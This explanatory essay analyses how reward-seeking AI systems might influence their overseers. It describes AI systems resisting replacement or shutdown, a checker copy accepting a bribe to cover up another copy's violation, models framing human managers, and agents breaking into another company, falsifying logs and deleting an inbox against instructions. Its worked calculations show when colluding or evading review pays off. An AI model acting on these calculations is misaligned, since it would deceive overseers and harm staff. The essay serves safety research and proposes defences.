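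Promises to an AI system are just as weak. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider systems that are at least as capable as humans and pursue their own goals. They point out that such a system would be the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlapped 40% with the company's, the company would want to replace it with one whose goals overlapped 80%. The system would expect this and have a strong reason to resist, which would give people a stronger reason to shut it down.

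Salib and Goldstein model the result as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. The invented payoffs below illustrate this, with the humans' payoff first in each pair.

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

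If the AI stays peaceful, the humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking back and 0 by doing nothing. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening an AI system with legal penalties would add little deterrence, because the system already expects the company to shut it down. They also reject giving AI systems a right not to be shut down, because it would help the AI only at humans' expense, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew more powerful.

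They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. People might then promise a system some computing power for its own purposes in return for a cancer cure. A court could not enforce a promise by the two sides not to destroy each other, since a breach would leave nobody to sue, but it could enforce many small bargains that benefit both sides. If peace also let each side gain 1 a year from trade for ten years, the payoff from mutual peace in the table would rise from 3 to 13, compared with 5 for attacking a peaceful partner.

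With these numbers, attacking is still the best response to an attack. Trade makes peace worth keeping as long as each side expects the other to keep it, but it doesn't create that expectation. The argument also works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that even if AI systems became better than people at everything, their time might become so valuable that they would still pay people to do the less valuable work.

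For reward-seekers, the larger problem is their short time horizon. The prospect of ten years of profitable trade would not restrain an agent that wants a high score for this afternoon's repair. A deployment influence-seeker might care more about future trade, though a contract that paid it in computing power might not satisfy it. Property rights would also remove the money obstacle described earlier, because a system with its own bank account could hire helpers legally. The proposal is strongest for systems with ambitious long-term goals, which would otherwise have the most to gain from fighting. The case for it is entirely theoretical. Trade as a route to influence is also supported only by argument, since no public case involves a system trying to buy influence over its own score.

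### Promises made to a reward-seeker

Outsiders could also recruit the system. Many fitness-seekers have modest wants, which makes them easy for a developer to satisfy but also easy for others to win over. Mallen's May essay for Redwood Research describes how a person trying to seize power, or another AI system with larger ambitions, could promise a reward-seeker a high score later in return for help now. Mallen thinks this might be a crucial part of how AI systems that care only about their own scores could come to act together against their developers.

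A system that cares only about its reward should accept such a promise when

p × V > c

Here p is the chance that the promised reward arrives, V is its value to the system, and c is the downside of accepting, including any reward the system gives up and any penalty it risks.

Suppose the developer uses one copy of the coding agent to check another copy's work for misconduct. A reward-seeking checker would normally have no reason to cover for the other copy. The checker finds a serious violation and would get a reward of 1 for reporting it, but the other copy promises it 20 to stay silent. If the checker stays silent, it forgoes the reward of 1 and runs a 30% risk of a penalty of 2, so c is 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6. The promise is worth accepting only if p is above 1.6/20, or 8%.

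If the other copy has a 10% chance of ever gaining control of the scores, and would then keep its word half the time, p is 5%. The promise is worth 1.0, and the checker should report the violation. If the chance of gaining control rises to 20%, the promise is worth 2.0, and the checker should keep quiet. This agrees with Mallen's view that such promises would become credible once AI systems looked capable of taking over. Until then, most would come from parties unlikely to be able to keep them.

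The result also depends on how much reward the system can use. If the checker can't score any reward above 1, V can't exceed 1, and even a guaranteed reward would not make up for the 1.6 the agent would lose by accepting. An agent stuck on an impossible task gives up almost nothing by accepting, so a small and doubtful promise might be enough.

Mallen suggests that the system might not need to receive a promise. He expects whoever ends up in power to use at least a small share of their resources to reward AI systems that helped, because so little would be needed. A system that foresaw this might start helping the likely winner without any contact between them. Mallen calls such future rewards *distant incentives*. The winner might later reward the helpful action itself, for instance by scoring a stored record of it. Another method is *anthropic capture* (unrelated to the company Anthropic).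 The winner would run many simulations of the system's present situation, and a system that couldn't tell whether it was in one might do whatever the people or AI running the simulations would reward.

Mallen calls this plausible but quite uncertain. He expects distant incentives to matter most when a system is doing or checking the most important work, because that is when the most parties would want to influence it. He thinks that in the worst case, these incentives could make a system with very modest goals behave as dangerously as one plotting to take power for itself.

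Distant incentives can also favour the developer. Suppose the developer has an 80% chance of staying in control and, if it does, a 10% chance of later giving the same reward of 20 to a checker that reported honestly. The checker's expected reward for honesty is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6, more than the 1.0 it could expect for staying silent in the first version of the example. A system would have reason to side with an adversary only if it thought the developer was likely to lose control, or unlikely to reward anyone afterwards.

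These promises are weak for several other reasons. Even a promiser willing to keep its promise would have to remember who helped and be able to verify it. With distant incentives, the system must guess who will win and what they would have wanted, with no one to ask. An explicit offer might be a test by the developer, and models that have learned to suspect tests may be especially suspicious when the stakes look high. A reward-on-the-episode seeker has a further reason to decline, because a reward given next year matters to it only if it counts towards the present episode.

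The idea that an AI system could recruit others by promising them a reward is supported only by argument. During the Hugging Face attack, a recruiter won over a hesitating agent by appealing to the good of the group, without offering a reward.

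## Ways to make such influence less attractive or less effective

A developer that wants to keep the coding agent away from its reviewers and scoring computers can change what the agent wants, change which actions are worthwhile for it, or strengthen the people and organisations it might try to influence. In the payroll example, adding influence to honest work was worthwhile when (1 − p) × q > c × k. Better tasks raise p, the chance of succeeding honestly. Alert institutions lower q, the chance that influence works, and raise c, the chance of detection. An agent that doesn't seek reward has no reason to make this calculation.

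### Permission to cheat in training

Developers can't find every fault in their training exercises, so they will sometimes reward a shortcut. This may lead to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of misconduct starts to misbehave in unrelated situations.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, gave open models synthetic documents about loopholes, then trained them on programming exercises that contained those loopholes. In a later test, each model assisted traders at an invented firm. The firm's board would expand its AI programme if one more human manager was caught breaking the rules, and the model could frame a manager by fabricating the offence. Two versions of Olmo 7B that had learned to exploit the loopholes did this in 65% and 39% of runs, and two versions of Olmo 32B did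 so in 25% and 15%. Other misconduct was rarer and varied a lot between models.

*Inoculation prompting* tries to keep an agent that learns the shortcut from also learning the wider misconduct. In each training exercise, the developer includes an instruction that permits the shortcut, or even asks for it, and removes the instruction before putting the model to use. An agent that hardcodes the tested dates during training is therefore following instructions, so it is less likely to learn to cheat its developer.

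In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect harmlessly by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When every example came with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" similarly reduced emergent misalignment from training on three datasets, including one of reward hacks.

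The method can also reduce the hacking itself. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate study with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on hardcoded solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model was better at programming after training than before. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models hacked almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. But the instruction's wording matters: in a test of flattery, much of the benefit disappeared when Wichers and colleagues changed "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct".

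These studies mostly used prepared examples, whereas a coding agent learns by trial and error. The main evidence on trial-and-error training comes from Anthropic. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's 2025 finding that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic has since used the method in some of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

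Outside attempts to repeat the result have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that read that hacking counted as "aligned behavior" still learned to hack, but afterwards scored about as well on tests of misconduct as models that had never learned to. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit, and the average rate of misconduct was highest with their instruction inviting the model to hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed in a comment on these results that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much. Inoculation prompting is probably useful, but its effect seems to depend on details of training that nobody fully understands.

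### What inoculation leaves behind

The misconduct may also return when a later instruction resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction. The model behaved well when given no instruction but misbehaved under some harmless instructions, such as a line calling it a "truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, the unwanted behaviour returned under an instruction that meant the opposite of the original.

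Two features of Anthropic's training reduced this problem in the researchers' tests. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, repeating the training instruction produced misconduct in 11.6% of replies, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figure was 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers had removed it. These experiments were small and did not use reinforcement learning. A hospital that told its coding agent to make sure every check passes might still unknowingly repeat something close to the developer's training instruction.

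Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with an invented word that users can't type, and delete the word before release. In their main tests, typing the English instruction produced misconduct in 12% to 32% of answers after a standard version of the method, and in at most 8% after their version. Their version worked for reward hacks but failed for flattery and harassment. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour without removing it.

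Researchers have also tried to inoculate a model before the risky training begins. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model that bad behaviour belongs only in a specially named setting. This reduced the share of answers containing risky advice from 49% to 21%, but ordinary inoculation prompting worked better. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model then spoke well of hacking, but after learning to hack, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. A developer who only asked the model for its opinion of hacking would have wrongly concluded that the documents had worked.

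Inoculation prompting is most relevant to attempts to gain reward by influencing staff, because it may stop a model that cheats on code from becoming willing to frame or blackmail people. It helps less with a system that already seeks reward. These studies measured hacking and misconduct, but did not test whether a model chooses its behaviour by what it thinks its grader wants. The method also suits products like Composer poorly, because Cursor trains that model on real requests. Redwood Research points out that a developer would have to add the instruction to such requests afterwards, which probably works less well.

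Mallen and his colleague Anders Woodruff suggest accepting that flawed training may produce some reward-seeking, and choosing a safer form of it. Their *spillway motivation* is a desire for reward that the developer can easily satisfy and that responds only to the developer's rewards. If it worked, an outsider's promise of later reward would have no effect. The developer would introduce this motive through documents before reinforcement learning, so that training strengthened it instead of a worse one. The failure of Jose and Stastny's documents is a reason for doubt. However, the same researchers did manage to attach new ethical opinions to hacking, which is closer to what the proposal needs. Mallen also acknowledges that drawing attention to reward might make hacking more common.

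### Better grading and tasks that can be done

The simplest way to make such influence less attractive is to stop rewarding bad work. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their exercises, the models did not learn to hack and their misconduct did not rise. Redwood Research recommends focusing grading improvements on work that is hard to check, such as safety research, especially towards the end of training. A reward-seeker should adapt quickly to better grading, because it only has to learn what its grader now rewards.

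That would make its work more useful but would not change its motive. Closing off shortcuts can make it more attractive to seek reward by influencing people, so developers need to pair better grading with tasks the agent can finish. Before using an exercise, a developer can check that it has an honest solution, which many ExploitGym exercises lacked.

Real work comes without that guarantee, so a developer might also reward an agent for admitting that it has failed. Suppose an honest admission earns a reward of r. In the payroll example, influence had a 50% chance of working and a 30% chance of bringing a penalty of 1. On an impossible repair, an agent that simply admits failure gets r. If it also tries to get a lenient reviewer, and admits failure only when that doesn't work, it expects

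0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × r − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2 + 0.5r

Admitting failure is better whenever r is above 0.4. The agent would still have a reason to attempt difficult repairs first. With a 30% chance of success and r set at 0.5, attempting the repair and admitting failure if it doesn't work is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for giving up at once. But if effort counts against the agent, it may start calling difficult repairs impossible, and the developer would need some way to check those claims.

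The developer can also tell the system truthfully what earns reward. Redwood Research proposes a trusted part of the prompt that always describes the scoring honestly. A system that had learned to rely on this description could switch to a new target without retraining. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a small set of experiments, tests a related idea. It labels training examples with how the answers are evaluated, to see whether changing the label changes behaviour.

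In the Hugging Face attack, nearly all the agents in the sample wanted information about a scorer that didn't work as they thought. If OpenAI had described the real scoring, the agents would have had much less reason to break into another company. But they would also have learned that a flag obtained by cheating would pass, so a developer has to fix its scoring before describing it. Even a single lie could make systems distrust later descriptions. Mallen expects systems to learn from their interactions during use, and to stop believing descriptions once they discover that some were false.

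### Giving a system what it wants

Since many fitness-seekers would take few resources to satisfy, Mallen proposes giving them most of what they want as long as the developer doesn't catch them behaving dangerously. He compares this to how societies try to give people honest ways to get food, because most people would steal if they had no other way to eat.

The developer would first test the system's preferences by offering it choices on real tasks, such as between a guaranteed reward and a gamble for a larger one. The developer would then give a high basic reward for acceptable conduct and a small bonus for quality. If the system seeks reinforcement of its actions in training, the developer could calculate the resulting weight change and leave it out of the model that customers use.

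Suppose the coding agent gets 0.9 for any job in which the developer doesn't catch it undermining oversight, and up to 0.1 more for the quality of the repair. On an impossible repair, honest conduct earns 0.9. An attempt to get a lenient reviewer has a 50% chance of earning 1, a 20% chance of changing nothing and a 30% chance of losing everything:

0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.68

Under the original scheme, influence was worth 0.2 and honesty nothing. Now honesty is clearly better, even though the task is just as hopeless.

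The result depends on how much the agent trusts the promise of payment. If it puts the chance of payment at t, and successful influence would secure the full reward regardless, honesty is worth 0.9t and influence is worth 0.5 + 0.18t, so influence becomes the better choice when t falls below about 69%. The agent's power can also change the result, and Mallen accepts that the proposal can't keep a vastly superhuman system under control.

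He also expects it may make some systems put in less effort, because a better repair adds so little reward. Training could restore their effort but might also leave them dissatisfied with the basic reward. But a mostly helpful system that no longer had to worry about its score might do better work where nobody can check it.

A more serious objection is that the system may have mixed motives. If it mostly wants reward but slightly wants long-term power, then once its desire for reward is satisfied, its desire for power will determine most of what it does. The system would still have a lot to lose from being detected, but Mallen thinks satisfying it would probably be a bad idea. A developer would therefore need good evidence that the system doesn't want long-term power, which is much harder to get than evidence that it likes high scores.

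Even the first step has been awkward. When Mallen tried a simple version of the offer on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two samples it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. The denial could be accurate, or it could be a result of training.

If the proposal works, it makes small acts of influence less attractive on every route an ordinary reward-seeker might take. It also gives the system more to lose by accepting an outsider's promise, which makes distant incentives less attractive. It does little about a deployment influence-seeker, because satisfying one would mean letting a single model keep the most important work, which is expensive. Such a system could still seek influence through public opinion and government, the routes that make most sense for it.

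### Offers that reveal a motive

The *honest test*, in which a developer openly offers a system control of its own reward in a sealed setting, is also a kind of deal. A system that seeks only its current reward gets it, and the developer gets evidence of a motive that might otherwise stay hidden. The developer can then withdraw the model, improve its training or use the evidence to argue for slower development across the industry.

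A model that declines the offer may still be misaligned, and retraining can produce more such models. Suppose 100 training runs would produce 60 well-behaved models, 30 reward-seekers that accept the offer and 10 misaligned models that refuse it to avoid exposure. If the developer discards every model that accepts, 10 of the remaining 70 are misaligned, or about 14%, down from 40%. If it instead retrains the 30 until they refuse, and half become well behaved while the other half learn to hide their misalignment, 25 of the 100 are misaligned and the test can no longer detect any of them.

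Redwood Research thinks this effect could be large if a developer watched the results throughout training and kept adjusting the incentives. The test is therefore most useful to a developer that runs it rarely and is willing to abandon a model that fails. Competition makes that difficult, because abandoning a model is expensive and a retrained one will look fixed. A refusal also doesn't prove good character, because the system may have distrusted the offer.

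### Investigations after an incident

Outside investigators can make influence less effective by finding out what a system did and whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for such investigations. As The Decoder describes it, AI companies would keep systematic records of incidents and have outsiders lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones.

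The investigators would ask whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether copies worked together. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, which would require interviewing staff and examining the models and training data. The most thorough version includes *ablation*, which means removing part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

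METR's six-day inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was much narrower. According to the text reposted by beSpacific (2026), it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so METR could not judge whether the company had investigated thoroughly enough. Some critics want legislation that would give investigators access after serious incidents, even without the company's consent.

Incidents outside the large companies may not be investigated. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026), an online collection of case files, includes the case of an agent that deleted much of a Meta alignment director's inbox after being told not to act. The usual explanation came from the operator, and no one else had examined it.

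Investigations work best against break-ins, tampering and attempts to recruit outsiders, which leave records and victims. They offer little protection against slow persuasion, because people may not notice anything to investigate.

### Assessors inside the companies

An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works within a company and doesn't have to wait for something to go wrong. Two shorter exercises in 2026 suggest what such a person might find. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research tested the company's monitoring for misaligned behaviour and also found new weaknesses. METR has also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's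 August 2026 risk report.

How well an assessment limits such influence depends largely on what the assessor is free to publish. If an assessor found that a model was influencing decisions about its own release, a company with the right to delay publication could release the model before outsiders read the report. With a broad right to redact, the company could also remove the details outsiders need to judge the finding.

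Even with such limits, an assessor who is already in the building can notice things that a six-day visit would miss. The assessor could ask, for instance, why a manager changed the coding agent's reviewer and whether the agent had recommended the change.

Assessors make it harder for a system to mislead its developer's staff or distort a test without anyone outside finding out. Their reports also give customers and officials a source of information besides the company and its chatbot, which offers modest protection against influence through public opinion and government. But a model might also try to influence an assessor whose verdict affects its release, and assessors who use AI to read large volumes of records may depend on the systems they are judging. Assessors also need good security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and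 later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Evidence against staff

Checking where evidence came from would protect employees from the kind of false accusation that Golechha and colleagues staged. Before dismissing a reviewer over a damaging email or log, a company could find out which account created it and compare it with records that its AI systems can't edit. The Hugging Face agents falsified some records of their own work, so the company can't assume a log is genuine just because a computer produced it. METR's October 2026 article *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* argues for treating the tools that record AI activity as critical to security.

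Checking where information came from doesn't protect a company from being manipulated with true information. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the executive really was having an affair, and tracing the emails would only have confirmed it. The company would then have to ask who brought the information forward and what they stood to gain.

Sometimes the origin of an accusation will stay unknown. AI Investigations lists the attack on Shambaugh as a case where nobody could reliably identify who had deployed the agent. A company that can't trace an accusation could still investigate the accused employee, but it would have good reason to look for independent evidence before dismissing anyone.
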